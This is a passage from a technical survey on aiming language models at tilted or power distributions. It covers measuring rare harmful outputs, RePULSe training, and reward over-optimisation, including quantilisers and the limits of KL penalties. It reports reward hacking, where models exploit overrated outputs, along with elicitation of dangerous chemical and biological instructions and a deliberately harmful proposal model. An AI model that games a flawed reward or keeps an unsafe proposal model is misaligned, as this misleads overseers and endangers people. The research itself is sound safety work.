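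The probabilities used to compute importance weights may be slightly wrong. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) notes that the same model weights can produce different output distributions depending on the low-level software and on how a server groups requests. The reported probabilities may therefore differ from those the server used for sampling. If each token's log-probability is off by 0.01 in the same direction, the error over 1,000 tokens is 10 nats, which changes an importance weight by a factor of about 22,000. Independent errors of that size would typically add up to only about 0.3 nats. Total variation is less sensitive to rare texts than KL, but it can't exceed 1, so samplers that are far from the target all score close to 1 and are hard to tell apart.

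*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* checks samples without Z or exact samples, using the fact that the average log-probability of a text under the power distribution must rise with the exponent α. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one MATH500 question, the log-probabilities of texts from a particle sampler hardly changed as α rose from 1.5 to 4, so the sampler was not following its target. In a run with 64 particles and α = 4, the effective sample size fell to about 8 within 64 tokens of each resampling, and the final particles had only six distinct beginnings among them.

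The paper also trains a model towards the power distribution by minimising the reverse KL. The trained model's texts became more probable as α rose. The training loss equals the reverse KL minus log Z. Because log Z is unknown, a fall in the loss shows how much closer the model has come to the target, but not how far away it still is, although the paper presents the loss as a direct measure of closeness. The closer approximation improved on the accuracy of low-temperature sampling only when the base model was already reasonably well suited to the task.

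## Can these methods measure and reduce rare harmful outputs?

Let the potential φ be 1 for harmful texts and 0 for all others. The target is then the base model's distribution over harmful texts, and the normalising constant Z is the probability that the model writes a harmful text. A developer worried about harm therefore wants to estimate Z itself, whereas in the previous section Z was only an obstacle to measuring the KL divergence.

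Harmful outputs can matter even when they are very rare. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million replies would happen about 2,500 times a day.

Plain sampling is a poor way to measure the rate of rare harmful outputs. If the true rate is one in a million, the chance that n draws are all harmless is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about three million draws. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence therefore takes about three million draws with no harmful outputs. Measuring the rate takes more draws, because the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of harmful outputs seen, so a 10% error requires about 100 harmful outputs, or 100 million draws. The test for harm also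 needs a false-positive rate about as low as the rate being measured, since a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless text in 10,000 would raise about 100 false alarms for every harmful output.

### Sampling from a less safe model

The average importance weight can estimate Z from fewer draws if the proposal produces harmful text more often than the base model does. If the proposal were the target itself, every weight would equal Z and one draw would be enough. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses deliberately unsafe versions of the tested model as proposals. Its estimates matched those from plain sampling but took 10 to 20 times fewer draws. The method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 draws. At that probability, 500 draws from plain sampling would contain 0.05 harmful texts on average.

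A proposal that overlooks some kind of harm will usually make the model look safer than it is. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a LessWrong post, describes a related method for Qwen 3 4B, and a commenter gives an example of how it could fail. Suppose one mixes the original model with a second model that favours the insult "numbskull", then extrapolates from the mixtures back to the original. Mixing in more of the second model makes "numbskull" more likely but not "buffoon". The extrapolation may then put the rate of insults at one in a million, even if the original model writes "buffoon" more often than that.

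### Rare prompts

Sometimes an output is rare because the prompts that produce it are rare. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied this case in models that always pick their most likely next token, so that only the prompt was random. Prompts came from eight simple distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters, and the task was to estimate how often a given token would come next. The models had one, two or four layers, small enough to run on 2³² (4.3 billion) prompts per distribution and get nearly exact rates for comparison. The test tokens had rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, so plain sampling would usually have missed the token.

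Two of the methods used importance sampling to favour prompts where the model gave the token a high score. One adjusted each word of the prompt separately, using gradients to estimate its effect on the score. The other tilted the distribution over whole prompts by exp(score/β) and sampled from it with Metropolis–Hastings. A third method recorded the model's last internal vector for random prompts, split each vector into two uncorrelated parts, and paired every first part with every second part. This gives n² artificial vectors from n prompts, and the estimate is the share that would produce the token. The estimate is unbiased if the two parts are independent.

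Both importance samplers beat the recombination method, which beat a simple normal curve fitted to the scores. Adjusting words separately worked better on the smaller models, and Metropolis–Hastings worked better on the larger ones, probably because words interact more in larger models. The errors would probably be larger in practice. Wu and Hilton corrected each method's estimates with a curve fitted to other tokens whose true rates they knew, and a developer estimating an unknown rate has no such curve.

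Methods that estimate an output's probability without searching for inputs that produce it remain of interest, because that search can be infeasible. For example, if a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that yields a chosen output. But treating the hash as random immediately gives an estimate of that output's probability.

### Forecasting from a small test

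When outputs are random too, every prompt has its own Z. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the prompt's elicitation probability and forecasts its highest value among many more prompts than a developer can test. The forecast assumes that the tail follows the Gumbel distribution, a standard model of extreme values. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies −log Z for the most dangerous prompt by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has Z = e⁻²⁰ and the worst in 1,000 has Z = e⁻¹⁰. Since −log Z halves with each tenfold increase, the forecast is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, for the worst prompt in 10,000 and e⁻²·⁵, or 8%, for the worst in 100,000.

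The experiments tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts per substance. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer or keyword. The method fits its line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities among 100 to 1,000 test prompts. The table compares its average error, in orders of magnitude, with that of a log-normal curve fitted to all the test prompts.

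| Quantity forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a danger threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (1,000 test prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The Gumbel forecasts are safer than the log-normal ones because they were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72%.

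The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when each prompt is very unlikely to produce one. If a million prompts each have Z = 10⁻⁶, the chance that at least one produces a harmful answer is 63%. The forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did, and attackers who adapt to the model break that assumption. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test.

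### A ladder of rarer events

Another approach breaks one very rare event into several less rare ones. If s(x) scores how harmful a text is and L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K are rising thresholds, then, with L₀ low enough for every text to pass,

P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁ given s ≥ L₀) × … × P(s ≥ L_K given s ≥ L_{K−1})

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard algorithm, adaptive multilevel splitting, which can split a one-in-a-million event into six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. At each threshold, the algorithm drops the samples that score too low, copies the rest, and varies the copies with Markov chain Monte Carlo. With 1,000 independent samples per step, multiplying the six estimated fractions would give a probability with a relative error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need 18.5 million draws for the same precision. Copied samples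 are not independent, so the actual reduction in draws is smaller.

In August 2026, Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng combined such a ladder with learned twists in *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as training contrastive twists towards samples with progressively higher classifier scores. Twists are hard to learn when successes are rare, as explained earlier, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes the same difficulty for scoring models in general. The ladder helps because its first thresholds supply successes from the start.

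The ladder needs a graded score that rises as outputs get closer to the harm. Toxicity classifiers provide one, but many harms have no obvious halfway point. Xun and colleagues give the example of an agent that either tries to hack a website or does not.

Liu and Didier's weighted ensemble, from October 2026, draws every token from the base model instead of learning a proposal. At set points, it groups the unfinished texts by how likely they seem to turn harmful, judging by the model's internal activations. It then resamples the groups to about the same size without changing any group's total weight. Suppose 98 of 100 texts look harmless and two look worrying, each with a weight of 0.01. After resampling, there are 50 harmless-looking texts with a weight of 0.0196 each and 50 worrying ones with a weight of 0.0004 each. The final estimate is the total weight of the texts that turn out harmful.

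Liu and colleagues show that this estimate is unbiased no matter how the groups are formed, so a poor signal makes it less precise but adds no systematic error. The samples also remain usable if the developer later redefines what counts as harmful, whereas a proposal trained for the old definition may rarely produce texts that meet the new one. But an unbiased estimate can still be zero in most runs and far too high in a few, as happens with plain sampling of rare events.

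### Do the samples represent real failures?

A developer who wants to read a model's rare failures as well as count them needs samples that resemble what the model would really write. To test whether methods can produce such samples, Xun and colleagues drew 50 million replies of at most 50 tokens to each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a 0.8-billion-parameter model. From these they built 21 tasks with exact samples of behaviours such as profanity or an unexpected Chinese character, which occurred at rates between about one in 100,000 and one in ten. The methods being tested got only a yes-or-no label for each reply.

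The table shows three samplers on one task, profanity in reply to "what does 'get sandbagged' mean?" The model gives a profane reply 5.6 times in 100,000. Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. The divergences are in nats and compare only the profane replies. Each reply's contribution to the forward KL is capped at 50.

| Sampler | Model runs to build it | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
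|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on exact samples | 3,700,000 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Selected system prompt | 19,000 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Steering | 33,000 | 50.0 | 47.3 |

The base model is only log(1/Z) = 9.8 nats from this target. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, the selected prompt is therefore a worse proposal than the base model, although it makes the model swear far more often. The fine-tuned sampler is much better, but 3.7 million plain draws from the base model would have contained about 208 profane replies, enough to estimate the rate to within about 7%.

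On all the tasks, prompts and steering stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs, and fine-tuning on exact samples caught up with them after about a million runs. The more elaborate training methods, including distributional policy gradient and contrastive twist learning, were no more efficient than this fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues had better results with contrastive twists in 2024, but they used a classifier's probability as the potential, which guides learning before any text fully qualifies. Xun and colleagues left out methods that require graded scores, so their results aren't evidence against the ladder where a good score exists.

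Both divergences fell for every sampler tested when its next-token predictions were blended with the original model's for the first part of a reply and the original model then generated the rest. This change takes little extra compute. Prompts and steering also remained far from the target on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters.

### Training against outputs that seldom appear

Reinforcement learning is also limited by the scarcity of bad samples. An ordinary update directly lowers a bad text's probability only when the model generates that text. A text with probability one in 10,000 appears in about 10% of batches of 1,000 samples, and one with probability one in a million appears in 0.1%. As training makes bad texts rarer, fewer updates directly lower their probability, though indirect effects, such as penalties on similar texts, can still lower it.

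Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, propose a method called RePULSe that trains a second model to find these outputs. The second model, q, aims at the low-reward target from the first section, with the main model in its current state, p, in place of p0:

σ(x) = p(x) exp(−r(x)/β′) / Z

where a smaller β′ concentrates the target on the worst texts. Each training step has four parts:

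1. The main model answers some prompts, and a reward model scores the answers.
2. The second model answers the same prompts. The program gives each answer its self-normalised importance weight for the target.
3. The main model's weights move in the direction E_p[(r(x) − b) ∇log p(x)] − α E_σ[∇log p(x)]. The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning, with b as the average reward. The second lowers the probability of the weighted answers from part 2, and α sets its strength.
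4. The second model trains towards the target, which has moved because p has changed.

Suppose a bad answer has a reward of −5 and probability one in 10,000, all other answers have a reward of 3, and β′ is 1. The tilt favours the bad answer by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000, so it makes up 23% of the target. Once training has reduced its probability to one in a million, it makes up 0.3%. The second model now samples it less often than before, but still about 3,000 times as often as the main model does. A target limited to answers below a reward threshold would contain only bad answers at every stage. In limited tests, this target worked worse, perhaps because it gives no signal when no sampled answer falls below the threshold.

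The target is based on the current version of the main model because the most urgent bad answers are those the model still writes. A target based on the original model, p0, would keep producing answers that the main model no longer writes, and it also did worse in limited tests.

The choice of divergence matters more for the second model than for the main one. The main model can do well with a few kinds of good answer, but if the second model finds only one kind of bad answer, the others are left untouched. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a modified form of contrastive twist learning to train the second model with the forward KL, which penalizes it for missing parts of the target. The main model can't find the bad answers itself, because reweighting its samples doesn't help if none of them is bad.

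### How well does RePULSe work?

The cleanest test used DistilGPT2, a small language model, with the prompt "This man is a" and two-token answers. An answer counted as bad if it contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Because the answers were so short, the researchers could compute the total probability of bad answers exactly, from about 50,000 runs of the model. This probability fell quickly and then levelled off under standard reinforcement learning, but it kept falling to a much lower level under RePULSe, with almost the same average reward.

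Two larger experiments used 20,000 training prompts, some adversarial. In one, SmolLM-135M-Instruct wrote up to 20 tokens per answer, the penalty coefficient β was 0.2, and an answer counted as bad if its reward fell below −5. In the other, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote up to 100 tokens, β was 2, and the threshold was −7. Every method got the same number of samples, but RePULSe used half of them for the second model, so its main model received half as many updates.

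Zhao and colleagues varied the settings of each method and compared the best trade-offs between average reward, including the KL penalty, and the share of bad answers. RePULSe offered better trade-offs than the alternatives with Llama, and with SmolLM it did so where bad answers were rarest. The alternatives included a version that used the main model as its own proposal and one that penalised low rewards more heavily, so a heavier penalty on bad answers doesn't fully explain the gain. Models trained with RePULSe also appeared harder to break with adversarial prompts.

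These tests can't show that RePULSe works at the low rates of harmful output that motivated it. Each trained Llama model generated 10,000 test answers, and even if none were harmful, that would only rule out rates above about three in 10,000. Only the two-token test could detect much smaller probabilities.

The result also depends on training for long enough. Training takes longer to converge with weaker KL penalties. In those cases, RePULSe could beat the alternatives after the same number of updates, but it did much worse than the alternatives when they used their full sample budget. If a larger model is already well behaved when training begins, the second model may find too few bad answers to learn from.

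A reward threshold is also only a proxy for harm. The researchers set it low to catch mostly egregious answers rather than nonsense, so it misses some bad ones. They also used the same reward model for training and for scoring the results, so the experiments can't detect harms that the model fails to penalize.

*Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* provides separate support for the underlying idea. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty searched for varied unsafe answers and used them in safety training, which reduced the success rate of attacks by 33% more than training on unsafe answers from ordinary sampling did.

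RePULSe's second model is, in effect, trained to be harmful. The danger is slight with models this small, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a capable one could do serious damage if someone released, stole or misused it. They add that anyone could build something similar by running ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward's sign reversed, so publishing the method gives attackers little new. A developer who uses RePULSe at scale would still have to keep the second model secure. The unsafe proposals that Angell and colleagues use for measurement would need the same protection.

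## When is the target itself the wrong thing to aim at?

A perfect sampler would reproduce the target exactly, including any mistakes that come from the reward or the base model. Tilting exponentiates the reward, so a moderate error in a score can become a very large error in a probability.

### How one wrong score takes over

Suppose a chatbot answers a question with a mediocre reply 90% of the time, a good one almost 10% of the time, and a meaningless string once in a million attempts. The reward model gives the mediocre reply a reward of 0, the good one 1 and, by mistake, the string 3. The table shows how often the reward-tilted model writes each.

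| β | Mediocre | Good | Meaningless string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.8% | 23.2% | 0.002% |
| 0.5 | 54.9% | 45.1% | 0.02% |
| 0.25 | 13.8% | 83.7% | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 4.7% | 78.1% | 17.2% |
| 0.1 | below 0.01% | 0.02% | 99.98% |

At β = 0.1, the string's two extra points of reward multiply its probability relative to the good reply by e²⁰, or about 500 million. This far outweighs the base model's preference for the good reply, which is 100,000 times more likely there. As β decreases, the share of good replies peaks at 85% near β = 0.23, then falls sharply.

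The peak follows from a general rule. As 1/β increases, the average true quality of the target's texts changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true quality and reward among those texts. Stronger tilting therefore helps only while the target's higher-scoring texts still tend to be better. This can stop being true even when the reward model ranks the base model's usual texts well, because tilting moves the target towards unusual texts.

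A pass-or-fail test has no β to magnify its errors, but the filtered model keeps every text that wrongly passes. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and gives a wrong answer that passes the test once in 1,000, 91% of the filtered model's answers are wrong.

The target also gives zero probability to any text that has zero probability under p0, whatever its reward. Neural language models rarely assign exactly zero, but a useful text with probability 10⁻³⁰ needs a reward about 69β higher than a common text's to become equally likely under the target. Lowering β to make such texts more likely also raises the probability of rare texts that the reward model overrates.

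### Over-optimisation in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with GPT-3 models. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which served to train and test proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, they fitted the gain in gold score as

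best-of-N: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. The best-of-N gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that d, which is four times the KL. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A KL penalty acted like early stopping, because the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

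Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall if the noise is independent of true quality and both are normally distributed, because the gold score would then keep rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. The fall therefore requires other kinds of error, such as features that raise the proxy score but lower the gold score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods like DPO, which train no separate reward model.

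### Does closer sampling help?

These experiments don't isolate the target's effect, because best-of-N doesn't aim at a fixed tilted model and most of Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a direct test with a method called Best-of-Poisson, which draws one plus a Poisson-distributed number of replies and returns the one with the highest reward. If each reward is replaced by its percentile among the base model's replies, this method's reverse KL from a tilted model with the same average reward is at most 0.007 nats.

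In one experiment, researchers drew 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts from a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. Reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, supplied the proxy scores, and a larger reward model supplied the true scores. Where over-optimisation occurred, the true score rose and then fell under both best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson, so sampling almost exactly from a tilted target didn't prevent it.

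Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for these methods, the true score has at most one turning point as optimisation increases. The score could still rise throughout, so the theorem doesn't support their claim that reward hacking is inevitable. Having at most one turning point makes the best setting easy to find. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for it using conditions like the covariance rule above, and needs true scores for a calibration sample. If the proxy is wrong from the start, the best setting leaves the base model unchanged.

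Whether closer sampling helps depends on which side of the peak β is on. In the chatbot example with β = 0.1, choosing among 1,000 draws in proportion to exp(r/β) returns a good reply 99.9% of the time, but only because the meaningless string is usually not among the draws. With ten million draws, the string is almost always present and almost always chosen, so the less accurate sampler is much safer here. Huang and colleagues use the same mechanism to prove that best-of-N can do badly. In their worst case, an overrated text has a probability of at least 3/N, so it turns up among N draws at least 95% of the time.

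With a larger β, better sampling helps, as QAlign's steady improvement on school mathematics showed. Relying on a poor sampler for safety is risky, because adding computing power removes the protection.

### How far to tilt

The right amount of tilting should depend on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study this with M comparisons and a limit K on the KL from the base model. If true rewards are normal with standard deviation s, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

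s √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the chance that any given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. Beyond a KL of roughly log(pM), further tilting has nothing more to gain from the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more nats.

Their bounds put the useful KL between about 6 and 12 nats for 100,000 comparisons and p = 1, and a smaller p lowers this range. For normal rewards, the tilted model's KL is s²/(2β²), so the range corresponds to a β between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues' β of 0.03 for summaries would correspond to 556 nats. Their training runs stopped far short of that target, which was probably good because it is well above the useful range.

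Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root-of-logarithm law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation for both best-of-N and tilting. The theory unrealistically treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so comparisons give no information about responses that nobody compared, whereas real reward models generalise to such responses. The bound also limits only the possible gain, so it doesn't predict how much damage excessive tilting does.

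### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty is supposed to limit such damage by keeping the model near texts that the reward model scores reliably. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it can't do so when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−kt), as in a power law. With such a reward, a model can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

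The proof moves a little probability to extreme texts. Raise the total probability of texts with rewards above t to c/t, keeping their relative probabilities the same. If the base average is zero, the new average is about c or more, and the KL is roughly

(c/t) × log( (c/t) / P(r > t) )

With c = 10 and t = one million, the extreme texts appear once in 100,000 replies. If P(r > t) = 1/t², the KL is about 0.00015 nats and shrinks as t grows. If P(r > t) = e^(−t), which is not heavy-tailed, the KL is about 10 nats and does not approach zero as t grows.

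Now suppose the reward is true quality plus an error, where the error is heavy-tailed and true quality is light-tailed. A model with a tiny KL from the base model has almost the same average true quality, so the huge average reward is almost entirely error. No positive β gives a tilted target in this setting, because Z, the average of exp(r/β), is infinite. Filtering out texts below a reward threshold doesn't solve the problem either. Under slightly stronger assumptions, including that the error is independent of quality, the average quality of the remaining texts is no better than the base model's in the limit as the threshold rises.

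The result is more favourable when the error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed. If quality also has no upper limit, the tilted model's average quality grows without limit as β shrinks. Kwa and colleagues show that even a slight dependence can break this result. Suppose a reward model scores excellent and terrible texts exactly right but makes large, unbiased errors on middling ones. The highest scores then belong mostly to middling texts whose errors raised their scores, so selecting for ever higher scores brings average quality back to the middle.

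A reward model with a limited input length can't strictly have heavy tails, because it can score only a finite number of texts and so has a highest reward. But its rewards could still behave like heavy-tailed ones over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal. The researchers also searched for high-scoring token sequences, but the best one was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

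This evidence suggests that heavy tails are not the usual cause of over-optimisation in such models, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Dependence between error and quality is a likelier cause. Pass-or-fail and clipped rewards are bounded, so they cannot have heavy tails, but clipping can introduce other errors. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would be penalised no more for a huge loss than for a large one.

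### Quantilisers

Another response is to choose a target that limits how much any text's probability can rise. Jessica Taylor proposed one at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her "quantilizer", an agent that picks a random action from the top few per cent of some trusted distribution, ranked by expected utility. With the base model as the trusted distribution, the target is

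σ(x) = p0(x)/f if x is in the top fraction f by reward, and 0 otherwise

This is a filtered model with the pass mark set so that Z = f. Let c(x) be the harm that a text does, which can be any non-negative number and which nobody needs to know. Then

E_σ[c] = Σ p0(x)c(x)/f, summed over the top texts

≤ Σ p0(x)c(x)/f, summed over all texts

= E_p0[c]/f

A quantiliser with f = 0.1 causes at most ten times the base model's expected harm, however wrong its reward is. No other target with the same guarantee has a higher average reward. To guarantee this limit for every possible kind of harm, a target must never make a text more than 1/f times as likely as the base model does, since all the harm might come from that one text. Under this cap, a target gets the highest average reward by making the top-scoring texts exactly 1/f times as likely, as a quantiliser does.

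The tilted model multiplies a text's probability by exp(r(x)/β)/Z, which can be enormous for a single overrated text. In the chatbot example, a quantiliser with f = 0.1 writes the meaningless string 0.001% of the time and good replies otherwise. A tilted model with the same KL from the base model, log(1/f) = 2.30 nats, writes the string 6% of the time. The KL limit alone would allow up to 20%, because it constrains an average over texts instead of each text separately.

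This choice of f favours the quantiliser because good replies make up almost exactly the top tenth. With f = 0.5, 80% of its replies would be mediocre, and with f at one in a million, it would write only the string.

Best-of-N has the same kind of cap, with N in place of 1/f. Sriraman and Block's variant, which picks at random from the top N/M of N draws, approximates a quantiliser with f = 1/M. In their bound, the loss from a flawed reward model is proportional to M times the rate at which that model misranks pairs. Tilting has a similar cap if one first converts rewards to percentiles. With β = 0.1, no text then becomes more than about ten times as likely as under the original model. Best-of-Poisson approximates this percentile version, so Khalaf and colleagues' experiments with it may understate the damage from tilting by raw scores.

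The cap also limits the probability of good texts. If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a quantiliser with f = 0.01 solves it at most once in 10,000. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects weaker optimisation in general as a safety measure, because it would probably reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. The paper favours limiting how far ahead a system plans.

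Repeated use weakens the guarantee as well. An agent that quantilises each of 20 decisions with f = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of decisions 10²⁰ times as likely, which matters if the harm comes from the decisions in combination. Quantilising the whole sequence at once limits the factor to ten but allows much less improvement per decision.

*When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, examines the assumption that the reward's hidden errors only make texts worse than they appear. If hidden losses have a known limit, maximising the reward can give a better guarantee than quantilising. If hidden gains and losses can both be unlimited, only copying the base distribution gives any guarantee, because a quantiliser might lose large benefits that the base distribution provides. The post also argues that penalised rewards give no protection, because an agent that maximises one tends to settle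 on a single action. The tilted model spreads its probability across many texts, so this argument doesn't apply to it, but it has no general limit on harm either.

### Trusting the base model

A limit on harm relative to the base model is useful only if the base model is safe enough to begin with. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, but asks where a trusted heap would come from. A base model trained on internet text has learned from insults, scams and faulty code as well as good writing, so a limit of ten times its rate of harm may be too high.

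A base model usually predicts what people would write, and because it is uncertain, it can give some probability to actions that a trusted person would never take. Suppose it gives one such action a probability of 1%. A model that always takes this action has an infinite KL from the person's true behaviour but only log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats from the prediction. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that, for this kind of reason, a KL limit relative to a Bayesian predictor can't reliably control a sufficiently advanced agent. They say that current systems are too weak to show the failure in full, but an experiment with a fine-tuned language model suggested that it could matter in practice.

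### Proportions or the best answer?

Even with a perfect reward, people can disagree about whether it should determine how often a model gives each answer or only which answer is best. Korbak and colleagues argue that a language model shouldn't always write the same text, even if that text is truly the best. This is persuasive for stories or brainstorming, where a second copy adds nothing. They acknowledge that in tasks such as translation and summarisation, a user may want only the best output. They reply that a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and that methods such as voting can use it to find better answers. But this is a reason to keep a distribution inside the system, which could still give the user only the best output.

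The exact proportions are also hard to justify. Most reward models are trained on the assumption that the difference between two scores is the log odds that a person prefers one reply to the other. Suppose people prefer x to y 60% of the time and the base model writes both equally often. Considering only these two replies, the tilted model writes x 60% of the time with β = 1 and 98% with β = 0.1. If the base model writes y four times as often as x, the share of x with β = 1 is only 27%. The developer's choice of β therefore changes how often the model writes the reply most people prefer, and the choice of base model can make that reply the less common one.

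Matching the 60% doesn't necessarily serve the minority. If 60% of users always want x and the rest always want y, and the model's answers don't depend on who is asking, writing x 60% of the time satisfies 52% of users, while always writing x satisfies 60%. Proportional answers make more sense when the same person asks repeatedly and wants variety. A single score can also be the same whether the public is divided or individuals are unsure. Korbak and colleagues cite studies in which annotators agreed only 68% and 72% of the time, and note that many projects recruited annotators from just one or two regions.

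Sriraman and Block question whether the sizes of the score differences mean anything, since people supply only comparisons. Best-of-N and quantilisers use only the order of the scores, which avoids this problem, but someone still has to choose N or f.

Defenders of explicit targets can reply that anyone who trains with a KL penalty has already chosen a base model, a reward and a β, even if they don't think of these as defining a distribution. Writing the target down lets others ask whether a bad output comes from the target or from poor sampling, as Korbak and colleagues emphasise. It also lets them calculate, as above, how much a 60% majority counts or how far a rare text's probability can rise. But users benefit only if the developer publishes these choices, and the formula doesn't show which texts the reward model overrates.
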